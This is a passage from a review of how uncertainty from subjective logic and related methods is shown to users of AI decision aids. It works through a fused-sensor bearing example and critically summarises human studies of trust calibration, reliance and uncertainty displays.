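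Users may interpret a verbal probability differently from what was intended. *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, by Marusich, Files and colleagues, cites a review that found the numbers attached to such words vary between people and between contexts. Even with agreed definitions, "likely" could cover both 0.673 and 0.721, which lie on opposite sides of the threshold.

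An alert that appears only when u is high takes the least attention, but users may take its absence as a sign that the output is right. It would not appear for (0.45, 0.45, 0.10), even though an inspection is worth as much there as for any other opinion with P = 0.5. Whether it appears also depends on the fusion rule. If the threshold were u = 0.5, only one of the six fusion results for the bearing would trigger it, the one from cumulative fusion with u maximized. It would be better to show the alert when some available check is worth more than it costs.

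Of these formats, only the three numbers and perhaps the triangle clearly separate conflicting evidence from missing evidence. Jøsang and colleagues propose a pair of triangles for this. One shows how much belief is specific, how much is vague and how much is missing. The other, which shrinks as u rises, shows how far the belief conflicts. Users would have to learn six quantities, which seems a lot for someone on a factory floor, and the designers planned to follow up with a simulation, not a test with users.

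Marusich and colleagues doubt that any single format is best, since the right one may depend on the task, the moment and the person. They also report that practice with feedback can improve decisions, so a user's first encounter with a triangle or a Beta curve may not be a fair test of that format.

### The argument for rapid trust calibration

*Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* (Tomsett, Preece and colleagues, 2020) makes the best-known argument for showing u to users. Lance Kaplan and Federico Cerutti, whose work on subjective logic appears above, also co-wrote it. The paper starts with military coalitions, which form quickly and share software. An analyst may have to use another country's image classifier on data unlike its training data, with no time to learn where it goes wrong. If every decision has high stakes, trial and error is too risky, so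 the analyst has to judge case by case when to rely on the system.

Tomsett and colleagues argue that the analyst therefore needs two things. One is an explanation of each output, which shows what the system has learned. The other is a statement of uncertainty, which shows what it doesn't know. Their example is a classifier that identifies enemy vehicles from camera images:

- With one vehicle, the explanation reveals that the classifier relied on the camouflage pattern. The analyst knows that the enemy paints the same patterns on different vehicles, and so discounts the answer. Stated uncertainty would probably not have caught this mistake, because the pattern was familiar from the training data.
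- Another vehicle has a new pattern that the training data did not contain. The classifier reports high uncertainty, which warns the analyst not to rely on it. Here an explanation alone could mislead, because the classifier has no meaningful basis for its answer.

They name evidential deep learning as a promising source of such uncertainty estimates, partly because its outputs map directly to subjective logic.

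This is a hypothesis about how people will behave, and the example that supports it is one that Tomsett and colleagues themselves call somewhat contrived. For the hypothesis to hold, several things have to be true together:

1. High u must pick out the outputs that are more likely to be wrong. Evidential networks do this for some unfamiliar inputs and not for others.
2. The user must notice u and read it as a lack of evidence, not as the chance of error.
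3. The user must have something better to fall back on. In the earlier hypothetical case, relying on the system only when u was low gave 80 correct decisions out of 100. If the high-u cases are hard for people too, and the user is right in only 30 per cent of them instead of 70, the total falls to 60, the same as following the system every time.
4. The user must go on relying on the system when u is low, even just after it has made a mistake.
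5. There must be enough time to act on the warning.

The conditions that concern the user may not hold. Tomsett and colleagues discuss automation bias, where people accept a computer's output in place of their own judgement, and algorithm aversion, where they abandon a good algorithm after seeing it err. They also note that people reason poorly with probabilities, and that a 2019 survey of research on communicating uncertainty found no systematic studies of how uncertainty from missing knowledge affects decisions.

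Marusich and colleagues add that trust usually changes slowly and reacts more strongly to failures than to successes. This suggests that people would have to learn to adjust their trust rapidly from case to case, and that a display alone can't make them do so. They conclude that it may be too soon to judge whether communicating uncertainty is enough to calibrate trust.

### What else the user needs to see

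P and u describe the fused opinion but not where it came from. The simplest useful addition is to show what happens to P when each sensor is left out:

| Sensors included | P | Cheaper decision |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.721 | Stop |
| Without vibration | 0.769 | Stop |
| Without temperature | 0.735 | Stop |
| Without sound | 0.526 | Run |

The decision to stop depends on the sound sensor alone, so the user should have someone check that sensor before halting the line. The user cannot see this dependence in the fused opinion, (0.651, 0.209, 0.140).

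Kaplan and colleagues make a similar case for tracing uncertainty to its source, using an invented story about a commander who has to send medical supplies through a divided city. One route passes a marketplace with a camera, and a neural network classifies the activity there as normal or violent. The route has a 0.92 probability of being safe if the network reports normal activity, and 0.26 if it reports violence. In the story, the network can't classify the scene, and the opinion on the route is (0.79, 0.08, 0.13), with a probability of 0.855.

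An uncertainty of 0.13 would alarm few people, but the system also shows the commander that the uncertainty comes from the camera, so the commander has people watch the footage. They see a synchronised dance, which local experts recognise as a ritual before an attack, and the commander adds a heavy escort. The story was not tested with participants, and its ending favours the argument. It still shows clearly why the source of uncertainty matters, because the commander needed to know which missing fact could change the answer from 0.92 to 0.26.

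Users also need to know whether sources share evidence, because double counting can change a decision. One observation of wear gives (0.333, 0, 0.667) and a P of 0.667, so the factory should keep running. If two programs each report that observation as their own, cumulative fusion gives (0.5, 0, 0.5) and a P of 0.75, and the factory stops. Jøsang recommends that sources name the origin of any opinion they pass on from someone else, so the recipient can count it only once.

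The screen should show disagreement between the sources separately, because the fused uncertainty u can fall even when they conflict. For the bearing, it would be enough to list the three separate probabilities, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80, and mark the vibration sensor as the one that disagrees with the other two.

Marusich and colleagues warn that people struggle with many numbers at once, so a sensible screen would put the decision first and the other details behind it. It could say that the chance of wear is 72 per cent, just above the 70 per cent at which stopping is worthwhile, and that the sound sensor's reading raised it above that threshold. According to Tomsett and colleagues, people tend to say "chance" or "probability" when they mean randomness, and "sure" or "confident" when they mean knowledge. A message might therefore put the chance of wear at 72 per cent and add that the system is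 not very sure of that figure.

The user may also be a source. An experienced operator who has heard the bearing grinding has evidence that no sensor supplied. Blasch and colleagues fuse a machine's opinion with a person's and weight them by self-confidence. In their simulated example, where one source is confident and the other is close to guessing, the weighted result is nearer the truth than a plain average. They left work with real operators for later. Marusich and colleagues suggest asking users how confident they are both before and after they see the system's output. Only the first answer can count as independent evidence, because an operator who has read "72 per cent" may repeat it.

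## Human studies that use subjective logic itself

Tomsett and colleagues' case for showing u to users is a hypothesis about behaviour, so testing it requires experiments with people. Lance Kaplan, a co-author of that paper, called for such experiments a year later in *Robust uncertainty representation in human-AI collaboration* (Cassenti and Kaplan, 2021). He and Cassenti wanted to know how well users understand displays of uncertainty that include base rates, and whether training affects that understanding. They also proposed matching displays to people's preferences to get the best joint performance. This assumes, perhaps wrongly, that people prefer the displays that help them most.

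Only a few studies have involved both people and subjective logic. Some show users a subjective-logic opinion, some use a closely related method to compute what the display shows, and one uses subjective logic to measure how much users trust a machine.

### Opinions shown to the user

The most direct test dates from 2008. Ries and Schreiber, in *Evaluating User Representations for the Trustworthiness of Interaction Partners*, asked 32 people to imagine walking to a football match in Frankfurt while their phone looked for strangers nearby who were offering a song or a used music player. In each task, participants saw the records of two strangers and chose one to deal with. They made the same eight choices with each of three displays:

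- the opinion triangle;
- a row of one to five stars, with the number of past dealings printed beside it;
- the researchers' own display for their trust model, CertainTrust, which plots the share of good dealings against certainty on a background that runs from red to green.

CertainTrust is very close to subjective logic. If t is the share of good dealings, c the certainty and f the user's prior expectation, the model expects a good outcome with probability:

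E = t·c + (1 − c)·f

This is the projected probability P = b + a·u, with b = t·c, u = 1 − c and a = f. The main difference is that c reaches 1 after a preset number of dealings (20 in the published example), whereas u in subjective logic only approaches zero.

People took longest with the triangle, at about 74 seconds for six choices, compared with 46 with the stars and 45 with CertainTrust. Twenty-two people said they would prefer CertainTrust, nine the stars and one the triangle.

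Participants' choices differed much less between displays. With CertainTrust's own display, 94 per cent of their picks were the stranger the model would have recommended, compared with 93 per cent with the stars and 89 per cent with the triangle. These differences were not statistically significant, but with 32 participants the study could easily have missed a real difference of five points. The strangers were fictional, so the only measure of a good choice is agreement with the researchers' own model.

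Three of the choices reveal more about how people use uncertainty. Here they are as opinions, with W = 2 and a base rate of 0.5:

| Stranger A | Stranger B | P for A | P for B | Majority choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.33, 0.33, 0.34) | (0.40, 0.40, 0.20) | 0.50 | 0.50 | B |
| (0.71, 0.15, 0.14) | (0.32, 0.01, 0.67) | 0.78 | 0.65 | A |
| (0.15, 0.70, 0.15) | (0.15, 0.15, 0.70) | 0.22 | 0.50 | B |

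In the first row, the probabilities are equal and only u differs. Most people chose the stranger with the longer record, and with the stars everyone did. This choice is consistent with Jøsang's tie-breaking rule and resembles most people's preference with Ellsberg's urn.

In the second row, B's record is nearly perfect but amounts to a single dealing. Most people preferred A's longer, slightly worse record under all three displays, so they didn't need subjective logic to discount a short record.

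The stars did worst in the third row. With the stars, six people chose A, who had about eleven dealings, most of them bad, over B, about whom almost nothing was known. Two made that choice with the triangle and one with CertainTrust. Perhaps those six took a large amount of evidence as a recommendation. If so, combining evidence and outcome in one picture has some value, but the numbers are very small.

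CertainTrust's background colour showed users the expected probability, but the triangle left it out, so users had to work it out or do without. The study therefore doesn't show that the triangle's shape slowed people down, and a triangle with the probability printed beside it might have done better. But the study used only records of fewer than 20 dealings, which favours the triangle. The uncertainty u is 0.038 at 50 dealings and 0.020 at 100, and few people could tell those two points apart on a screen.

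Before showing any display, Ries and Schreiber also asked participants how many past dealings would be enough to judge a stranger. Most people said 6 to 10 for downloading a song and 21 to 50 for buying a used player for ten euros. People apparently want more evidence when more is at stake. In subjective logic, u depends on the amount of evidence and not on the stakes, so users who see u must still decide how much evidence is enough.

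### Three readers of a mock-up

Braines, Thomas and colleagues express opinions in words in *Subjective Bayesian Networks and Human-in-the-Loop Situational Understanding*. An ordinary Bayesian network links variables by fixed probabilities, such as the probability that one company's share price moves if another's does. A subjective Bayesian network uses opinions instead, so its output can also show how far to trust its conclusions when it has learned from little data.

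The main experiments in this 2018 work are about machines. The researchers trained networks on 10 or 30 days of stock market data and compared them with a network trained on the full data set, which they treated as the truth. With 30 days of German data, the subjective network predicted a typical error of 0.049, and the actual error was 0.047. In three of the four tests, it predicted its own error more accurately than two rival methods predicted theirs. This is good evidence that u can track error, which is what a user would need. The subjective network's projected probabilities are by design the same as an ordinary Bayesian network's, so the experiments don't show that it gives better ones.

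Only three people took part in the study, all staff members or students at Cardiff University. One was an expert in probabilistic inference, one had a basic understanding of it, and the third was a sociologist with little or no experience of it. They looked at pictures of a planned chat interface, which expressed the opinion (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) as "high confidence" that a share price was "very likely" to change. A more detailed version also showed the three numbers.

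All three rated the mock-ups on statements such as "I thought that the interaction was quite natural", and their ratings were mostly favorable. Extra detail in the text seemed to make the interaction feel less natural. The researchers thought this might be because of the scenario or because the networks were difficult to understand. The participants did not have to make any decisions with the interface, and the study had no other display for comparison.

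Ratings like these can't show whether people understood the opinions. One of the mock-ups answers a question about what happens if the share prices of Porsche and Continental both change. Part of the answer is that Porsche's price is "somewhat likely" to change, with low confidence, although that change was a premise of the question. The researchers don't mention this slip in their summary of the evaluation. A task with right and wrong answers would have been more likely to expose it.

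*Human-in-the-Loop Situational Understanding using Subjective Bayesian Networks* (Braines, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) is a later version of the workshop paper, with the subtitle "Experimental Results". Its abstract matches the earlier one and mentions no experiment with people.

### A related calculus behind the display

Researchers in Darmstadt later adapted the CertainTrust display for products that people rate on several qualities. *Communicating and visualising multicriterial trustworthiness under uncertainty* (Volk, Hauke and colleagues, 2014) introduced T-Viz, a circular chart with one segment for each quality. A longer segment means a better rating, and a wider one means more certainty. After a pilot study with eleven people, the researchers concluded that the chart was intuitive and clear.

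According to Kulyk and colleagues, the 2014 work and Volk's 2015 doctoral thesis together found that people decided faster with T-Viz than with ordinary star ratings. Their decisions were not significantly better, although T-Viz had a three-point advantage. This is the closest any of these studies comes to comparing a display of certainty with a simple score. It suggests that the extra information saved time and did no harm, but the time saving could be entirely due to T-Viz replacing several rows of stars with one chart.

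Kulyk and colleagues then tested T-Viz against two new designs, one with bars and one with stars, both using darker blue for more reliable ratings. They recruited 101 people online and analysed the answers of 93. Each participant saw pairs of charts and said which showed the higher or the more reliable rating, either for a single quality or overall.

For overall ratings, people answered more accurately with both new designs than with T-Viz. For single qualities, only the bars improved accuracy significantly. People also answered faster with the new designs, although the bars' speed advantage on single qualities was not significant at the usual threshold.

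Accuracy had little effect on which design people preferred. No design was significantly more popular than the others, and T-Viz, the least accurate for overall ratings, got the most votes. This is a problem for Cassenti and Kaplan's proposal to match displays to preferences, because factory operators might choose the chart they misread most often.

The researchers excluded five colour-blind participants because T-Viz relies on red and green. An installed display would have to work for colour-blind users too, and the bars and stars seem safer because they vary only in the brightness of one colour.

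These experiments test whether people can read a chart. The correct answer is whatever the chart shows, so a person can score full marks without knowing what to do with a rating of low reliability. The experiments also don't test fusion in the sense used for the bearing, where the factory's software combines several sources' answers to one question. T-Viz usually calculates its overall score with an AND rule, so the score reflects whether a product is good in every respect.

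Subjective logic could also choose what users see without appearing on the screen, for example by ranking search results. In the thesis *Logic Based Models for Information Retrieval in Social Media Contexts*, Sabbah (2023) used subjective logic to rank hotels from customers' reviews, but evaluated the rankings on data, without users. The thesis also includes two user studies, set in an online laptop shop, but these ranked results with four-valued logic, in which a statement can be true, false, unknown or contradictory.

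### Measuring the user's trust

Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRIDIT*, turn the calculus around. Their system, CRiDiT, holds an opinion on the proposition that a chatbot is trustworthy, and the opinion is meant to represent the user's view. The system compares that opinion with a separate estimate of how trustworthy the chatbot really is, and steps in when the two differ too much. It works as a loop:

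1. The participant writes a request to the chatbot. A hidden researcher can alter the request before it reaches the language model, to introduce a flaw, a correction or an explanation. The researcher records this as evidence for or against the chatbot.
2. The software fuses the evidence into a machine score, M, between 0 and 1. It uses a relative of Dempster's rule that shares out conflicting belief instead of discarding it.
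3. The participant reads the answer, accepts or rejects it and fills in four ratings. The software turns the decision into one opinion and the ratings into another, fuses them and takes the projected probability as the human score, H.
4. The software calculates the gap, H − M. If it is above a set threshold, the system reports over-trust. If it is equally far below zero, the system reports under-trust.
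5. The screen shows the scores and, where there is a mismatch, a standard warning or reassurance. The researcher can also prompt the language model to correct or explain itself.

Fifteen people used the system for tasks in hiring, finance or law, five in each field, which produced 144 logged steps. In one legal session, the participant began with H = 0.658 and M = 0.925, which counts as under-trust. The researcher later introduced flaws that lowered M to 0.492 while H was 0.876, a gap of 0.384. One step later, after the participant had seen the flawed answer, H fell to 0.650. Part of the apparent over-trust was therefore due to timing, because the system updates M before the participant sees the answer.

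Ding and colleagues report three ways in which the running system departed from its requirements. The first was the starting value of M, which was 0.925 in every session because the language model had scored that on a general knowledge test. The participants' starting scores ranged from 0.540 to 0.746, so the system diagnosed all fifteen with under-trust before they had typed anything. The system was following one written requirement, which called for a benchmark score as the starting point, but the trial showed that this requirement was a poor one.

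The second departure concerns risk. The designers set the lowest threshold, 0.06, for legal work so that the system would step in most readily there. But it detected a mismatch on 64 per cent of legal steps, compared with 69 per cent in hiring and 82 per cent in finance, because the gaps in legal work were smaller. The median gap overall was about 0.15, nearly twice the highest threshold (0.08, for hiring), so the system reported a mismatch most of the time.

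The system's policy for over-trust was to have the chatbot explain itself. Explanations that added background narrowed the gap in only one of four cases of over-trust, while corrections narrowed it in all six. Ding and colleagues therefore recommend corrections for over-trust.

The evidence for that recommendation is weak. A correction narrows the gap because the researcher records it as evidence in the chatbot's favour, which raises M. In three of the six cases, the participant's trust also rose. More trust may have been justified if a correction fixed the answer, but we can't establish that from M, which depends on a researcher's judgement and on weights the designers chose by trial and error. Under their formula, a flaw with a severity of zero still puts three-quarters as much belief on "untrustworthy" as the worst possible flaw does.

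H is also an imperfect measure of trust. The decision to accept or reject an answer has about 85 per cent of the weight in the fused opinion, so H mostly reflects reliance, which can differ from trust. In the opening questionnaire, people who worried more about privacy received a higher trust score because the designers did not reverse-score that item, whether by mistake or on purpose. The system compares only projected probabilities, so it treats a user with no settled view of the chatbot the same as one with long experience of it if their values of H are equal. The designers suggest taking uncertainty into account in the next version.

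All this makes it hard to tell why H stayed the same after 16 of 25 flaws. Participants may not have noticed those flaws, or may have noticed them and accepted the answer anyway. The standard warning also seemed to have little effect when it appeared alone, since H didn't change on 21 of 26 over-trust steps.

CRiDiT can't show that trust or decisions improved, because it had no comparison group and the researchers chose when to intervene. Eight of their 21 interventions came within two steps of a fall in H, so any later recovery might have happened without them. The study also had no independent standard for judging whether a participant was right to accept an answer. Ding and colleagues say they designed it to examine the system, not to establish effects on users.

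### The missing comparison

A search of these studies and the works they cite found no controlled trial comparing a subjective-logic display with a plain probability for fused sources. The search did not cover general databases or the news, so such a trial may exist elsewhere.

Such a study would not be hard to run. For the same bearings and fused sensors, one group of users would see only that the chance of wear is 72 per cent, and another would also see u. Mechanics would then open the bearings so that the researchers could score each decision by its cost. A third group could see the probability with a plain note such as "based on about 12 readings". If that group did as well as the group that saw u, the benefit would come from knowing the amount of evidence, and users would not need to learn what an opinion is.

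Users in such a trial would need the option of waiting for another reading. Without it, a well-calibrated P is all they need to choose, so the trial might show no benefit from u even if u is useful in a real factory.

Cassenti and Kaplan's question about base rates needs a separate test, because none of the studies above varied the base rate that users saw. The fused opinion on the bearing would suit this test. At the costs assumed earlier, lowering the opinion's base rate from 0.5 to 0.05 makes it cheaper to keep running than to stop, so a user who understands the display should change their decision.

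## Human studies of comparable uncertainty displays

Without a direct trial of u, the best available evidence comes from experiments that tested similar information in another form. Some show users a machine's stated confidence, which roughly corresponds to the projected probability P. A few add a separate statement about missing knowledge, which is the closest equivalent to u.

Researchers in this area usually call missing knowledge "epistemic" uncertainty and randomness in the outcome "aleatoric" uncertainty.

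### Splitting uncertainty into two kinds

Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing the Unknown*, ran the closest test of whether it helps to separate the two. Their participants, US residents recruited online, estimated house prices from the number of bedrooms and bathrooms, the living space and the median household income of the area. They then saw a simulated AI's price range and could revise their estimate. The researchers measured reliance by the "weight of advice":

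weight of advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) / (advised price − first estimate)

The advised price is the midpoint of the range. Someone who first estimates $300,000, sees a range centred on $400,000 and revises this to $350,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they moved all the way to the midpoint. The researchers left out values below 0 or above 1.2.

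Weight of advice doesn't measure accuracy. Raising an estimate of a house's value from $300,000 to $350,000 cuts the error from $80,000 to $30,000 if the house is worth $380,000, but increases it from $20,000 to $30,000 if the house is worth $320,000.

In the first experiment, 80 participants each priced 12 houses. The researchers told half of them that the width of the range reflected "data uncertainty", their plain name for aleatoric uncertainty, and the other half that it reflected "knowledge uncertainty". Everyone had to pass a comprehension test first. The stated uncertainty varied from 3 to 90 per cent.

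Reliance fell as uncertainty rose. The estimated fall was 1.5 times as steep for knowledge uncertainty as for data uncertainty, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.08). If the regression uses a scale from 0 to 1 for uncertainty, it implies that people whose first estimate lay outside the range gave the advice a weight of about 0.57 at 90 per cent data uncertainty and 0.42 at 90 per cent knowledge uncertainty. With 40 people in each group, the experiment can't establish whether that difference is real.

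People whose first estimate lay inside the range relied on the advice much less, and the degree of uncertainty hardly affected them. This is reasonable, since a range that contains their estimate gives them little reason to move to its midpoint. But a wider range is more likely to contain the estimate, so a very uncertain AI can seem to confirm what the user already thought. A display that shows the interval from b to b + u could have the same effect.

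The second experiment is more relevant to u. Another 80 people each priced 16 apartments. All had a tutorial on both kinds of uncertainty and saw a range that reflected the total uncertainty. One group also saw a separate rating for each kind, from "very low" to "very high".

Splitting the uncertainty did not change average reliance. The mean weight of advice was 0.446 with the split and 0.475 without it (p = 0.315). Within the group that saw the split, reliance fell as either kind of uncertainty rose:

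| Change in the rating | Estimated change in weight of advice |
|---|---|
| Data uncertainty, very low to very high | −0.267 |
| Knowledge uncertainty, very low to very high | −0.244 |

These figures again apply to people whose first estimate lay outside the range. The researchers found no significant difference between the two kinds at any level. The mean weight of advice fell from 0.88 when both were very low to 0.18 when both were very high. At the very high level the median was zero, so at least half of the responses ignored the advice. People had learned the distinction and passed a test on it, but they apparently treated both ratings as general reasons for doubt.

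An exploratory analysis found that people rejected highly uncertain advice more often when they saw the split between data and knowledge uncertainty. The adjusted p-value was 0.026 for data uncertainty and 0.053 for knowledge uncertainty, so the evidence is weaker for knowledge uncertainty, which corresponds to u. The split may not be the cause, because only that group saw the words "high" and "very high", which may work as a warning whatever they refer to.

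### What this implies for showing u separately

Adding u to a screen that already conveys overall uncertainty probably won't change average reliance much. Users may take u as one more reason to distrust the output, even after training on what u means.

However, the task gave participants no reason to treat the two kinds of uncertainty differently. They could not ask for more data before answering, so the sensible response to either was to give the advice less weight. The experiment therefore did not test the use of u to decide whether to wait for another reading.

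A display could also improve decisions without changing average reliance, if it made people follow good advice more often and bad advice less often. In the first experiment, the midpoint missed the true price by 0.75 times the stated uncertainty, so it made sense to rely less on uncertain advice. But Holstein and colleagues did not examine whether the final estimates were closer to the true prices, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

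The distinction may matter more to users who can choose what happens next. In *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), clinicians considered two scenarios, one for each kind of uncertainty, without being told the technical names. About 60 per cent said that the two required fundamentally different approaches to reviewing the case, and 23 per cent would have approached both in the same way. Their preferences for what the system should show also differed:

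| Preferred response from the system | Randomness | Missing knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise the competing options | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| Abstain from a recommendation | 15.3% | 46.9% |

These preferences suggest that trained people can see a practical difference when the system offers more than one response. But they are stated preferences, so they don't show whom the clinicians would have relied on or whether their decisions would have been better.

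### Does a stated confidence improve decisions?

Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023) measured decision quality directly in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*. They asked 445 people to classify individuals from census, credit or student records. One group had no help, one saw an AI's prediction, and one saw the prediction with a picture of its uncertainty.

Seeing the prediction improved accuracy considerably. Adding the uncertainty improved it further (p = 0.049), by about a quarter as much, judging from the test statistics. People's confidence in their own answers also tracked their accuracy better. The researchers didn't measure trust, and their main results don't separate reliance on correct predictions from reliance on wrong ones.

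Of the 148 people who saw the AI's uncertainty, 141 would have done at least as well by following the AI every time. The extra accuracy could have come from people deferring to the AI more often, without getting better at spotting its mistakes.

Their second experiment, with 600 people, tested whether showing the spread around a probability as well as a single figure helps. Adding the spread made no significant difference to accuracy (p = 0.60), and neither did the choice between a needle and a plot of dots (p = 0.69). This is the nearest thing to a comparison of P with and without a measure of its reliability.

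This result isn't strong evidence against u, though. The researchers produced the spread by making small random changes to each case 100 times and recalculating the probability, so the spread measured how sensitive the prediction was to noise in the input, not how much evidence supported it. Participants also had to choose one of two answers immediately, and a well-calibrated probability is enough for that.

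The form of the display can still matter in particular cases. Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, had 104 people match customers' emails to prepared replies, with an AI that ranked the replies. In two of the ten cases, the AI ranked a wrong reply first and the right one second:

| Scores of the wrong and right replies | Traffic lights | Correct with numbers | Correct with lights |
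|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.24 | Yellow and red | 51 of 53 | 43 of 51 |
| 0.57 and 0.43 | Both yellow | 35 of 53 | 45 of 51 |

Perhaps two yellow lights led people to read both replies, while the numbers made them more likely to choose the wrong one. But with only two cases, other differences between the emails may explain the result. Markus and colleagues also found a difference they couldn't explain in a case where the AI was right.

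### Confidence that changes reliance but not accuracy

A longer experiment shows that a display can change people's behaviour without helping them. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students chose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 200 missions. An automated adviser recommended the better vehicle 75 per cent of the time. About half the students also saw whether it was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and learned in training that these meant 90 and 60 per cent.

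The students relied less on advice marked "somewhat confident", so they rejected more of the wrong recommendations but also more of the right ones. Their ability to tell right advice from wrong did not improve, and their reported trust did not differ from that of students who saw no confidence labels.

One reason may be that advice with a 60 per cent chance of being right is still better than a coin toss, so a student with no other information should follow it, just as they should follow advice with a 90 per cent chance. The label could improve decisions only if it prompted students to check the less certain advice and they checked it well.

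*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* contrasts this with McGuirl and Sarter's 2006 study of pilots dealing with icing. In that study, low-confidence advice was right only 25 per cent of the time, so rejecting it was usually correct. Pilots who saw the confidence were less likely to accept wrong advice. Similarly, a change in the bearing's P matters to the decision only if P crosses the threshold of 0.7.

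The experiment also varied how much of the adviser's reasoning the students could see. The fuller display showed how the adviser had scored each vehicle and which environmental factors it had counted, leaving out the symbol for any factor it had missed. Students who saw this display used the advice more accurately, decided faster and reported more trust. Their accuracy improved because they accepted more correct advice. They were no better at rejecting wrong advice, and they became more inclined to agree with the system overall.

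*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) later used the same kind of task to test feedback about trust. The system told participants whose trust was inappropriate to take their time and check the display carefully. The fuller display again improved how accurately people used the advice, as well as decision time, workload and reported trust. The feedback did not improve accuracy, either alone or combined with the fuller display.

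The difference makes sense because telling an operator to be careful doesn't help them find the mistake, whereas seeing that a factor is missing from the graph might. For the bearing, this favours showing the user that the decision depends on the sound sensor rather than warning them that they trust the system too much. The result is weaker evidence about u, which neither display showed.

### Uncertainty about each part of an answer

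A display can show one uncertainty value, u, for a fused opinion, or the uncertainty of each source. Displays for language models involve a similar choice, because one answer may contain several claims. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding.

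One group saw no uncertainty, and the other three saw it for the whole answer, for each step of the reasoning or for each word:

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreement with the model | Questions with a web search | Confidence in own answer (1–5) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 34.2% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| The whole answer | 65.7% | no significant change | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| Each step | 66.9% | 24.7% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
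| Each word | 73.0% | no significant change | 4.16 | 64.8% |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy or reported trust in the model. Marking each word increased reliance, measured by agreement, by about six percentage points for both correct and wrong answers. Because half the answers were wrong, the benefit and the harm roughly cancelled out.

Showing uncertainty for each step reduced web searches, which Villavicencio and colleagues interpret as people depending more on the model and its uncertainty cues. However, people in that group searched on 16 per cent of the questions the model had answered correctly and 34 per cent of those it had got wrong. The second figure is about the same as the overall rate without any display, so the display may have saved people unnecessary searches without reducing useful ones. This is what u is supposed to do for someone deciding whether to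 get another reading.

Even so, the extra searches on wrong answers did not produce better final answers. The questions were hard, and one participant who reported checking carefully still got only half of them right. The researchers also did not limit the study to answers for which the model's uncertainty was accurate. If the model gives low uncertainty for a wrong answer, a more detailed display will show that misplaced confidence in more places.

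### A machine that knows when to ask for help

*Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) mainly varied the quality of the uncertainty estimates. People worked with two image classifiers that were both right 80 per cent of the time. One took its confidence from its softmax probability, and the other from a second neural network trained to predict whether the classifier's label was correct. Each classifier requested help when a decision model indicated that it was needed, and the person then had five seconds to take over or leave it alone.

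The researchers ran two rounds with eight people each, and everyone worked with both classifiers on 50 images apiece. Reported trust was about 34 per cent higher for the better self-assessor in the first round and 52 per cent higher in the second. They summarise this as about 40 per cent more trust and 5 per cent better team performance. The detailed figures for the first round are:

| Measure per 50 images | Softmax confidence | Trained self-assessment |
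|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary takeovers | 9.37 | 4.10 |
| Machine errors left uncorrected | 4.75 | 2.37 |
| Team accuracy | 90% | 95% |

Participants made better decisions with the second classifier because they relied on fewer of its wrong labels. A classifier that is right 80 per cent of the time makes about 10 errors in 50 images. Participants left nearly five of these uncorrected with the first classifier and just over two with the second, which accounts for the five-point difference in accuracy. Their higher trust in the second classifier also seems justified, because although it was no better at labelling images, it better indicated when its labels needed checking.

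The design suited this kind of system unusually well because the images were clear photographs of things such as cats and ships, so people could almost always correct the machine if they looked. Participants saw a request for help before deciding but saw the confidence score only afterwards, so the experiment is better evidence for a well-timed alert than for a displayed confidence score.

All 16 participants were engineers and scientists at HRL Laboratories, which developed the system, and Warmsley and colleagues have a patent pending on it, so the result needs to be replicated elsewhere. It is still useful evidence that better information about uncertainty can improve decisions even when the machine's average accuracy stays the same, if the user has a good answer of their own to use instead.

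### When users see several sources

All these displays came from one adviser. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested a setup much closer to fused sensors in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. In a preregistered experiment, 240 people judged the prices of used cars with help from an AI that combined separate assessments of each car's photographs and specifications. Some saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the two assessments.

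The researchers chose the cases so that the combined advice was right 75 per cent of the time whether the two assessments agreed or conflicted, which meant that agreement didn't indicate whether the advice was correct. People followed the advice more often when they saw the two assessments agree, including when the advice was wrong, but seeing a conflict didn't change their decisions. Showing the two assessments therefore increased reliance on the advice without helping people tell right advice from wrong.

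Adding explanations did improve decision accuracy, but it too made people follow the advice more. When the advice is right three times out of four, following it more often can raise accuracy even if the user's judgement does not improve.

The response to agreement would be sensible if the sources made independent errors. But the same display could persuade the user just as strongly if a shared loose bracket caused two sensors to make the same error. Conflict between sources carried no information about errors in this experiment, so the people who ignored it lost nothing, and we can't tell whether they would have ignored a useful warning.

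Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, along with what the conflict means for reliability and what caused it. For the bearing, that would mean hiding the three sensor probabilities when they agree. The user then couldn't notice that one sensor supplied most of the evidence, so it might be better to keep the list and say how independent the sources are. There is little evidence for either version yet.

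Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, showed 348 people advice from one, three or five AIs. The tasks were to predict a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, and whether someone would want a second date. Each participant answered alone first, then saw the AIs' predictions and explanations one after another and gave a final answer. Every AI was right in exactly 70 per cent of cases.

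People made more accurate decisions with advice from three AIs than from one, but five brought no further gain. Strong consensus among the AIs led people to follow wrong advice, a single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform, and wide disagreement among the AIs left people confused about when to rely on them.

The makeup of the panel may partly explain why using five AIs brought no gain. If the AIs had made independent errors, a majority of three would have been right 78 per cent of the time and a majority of five 84 per cent. But they were decision trees from a single random forest, a method that trains many simple models on samples of the same data, so their errors were probably correlated.

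Neither experiment varied how much evidence the sources shared, so neither shows whether users would give less weight to two sensors' agreement after learning that the sensors share a power supply. Designers of fused displays most need to know this, because the fusion rules also depend on how much evidence the sources share.

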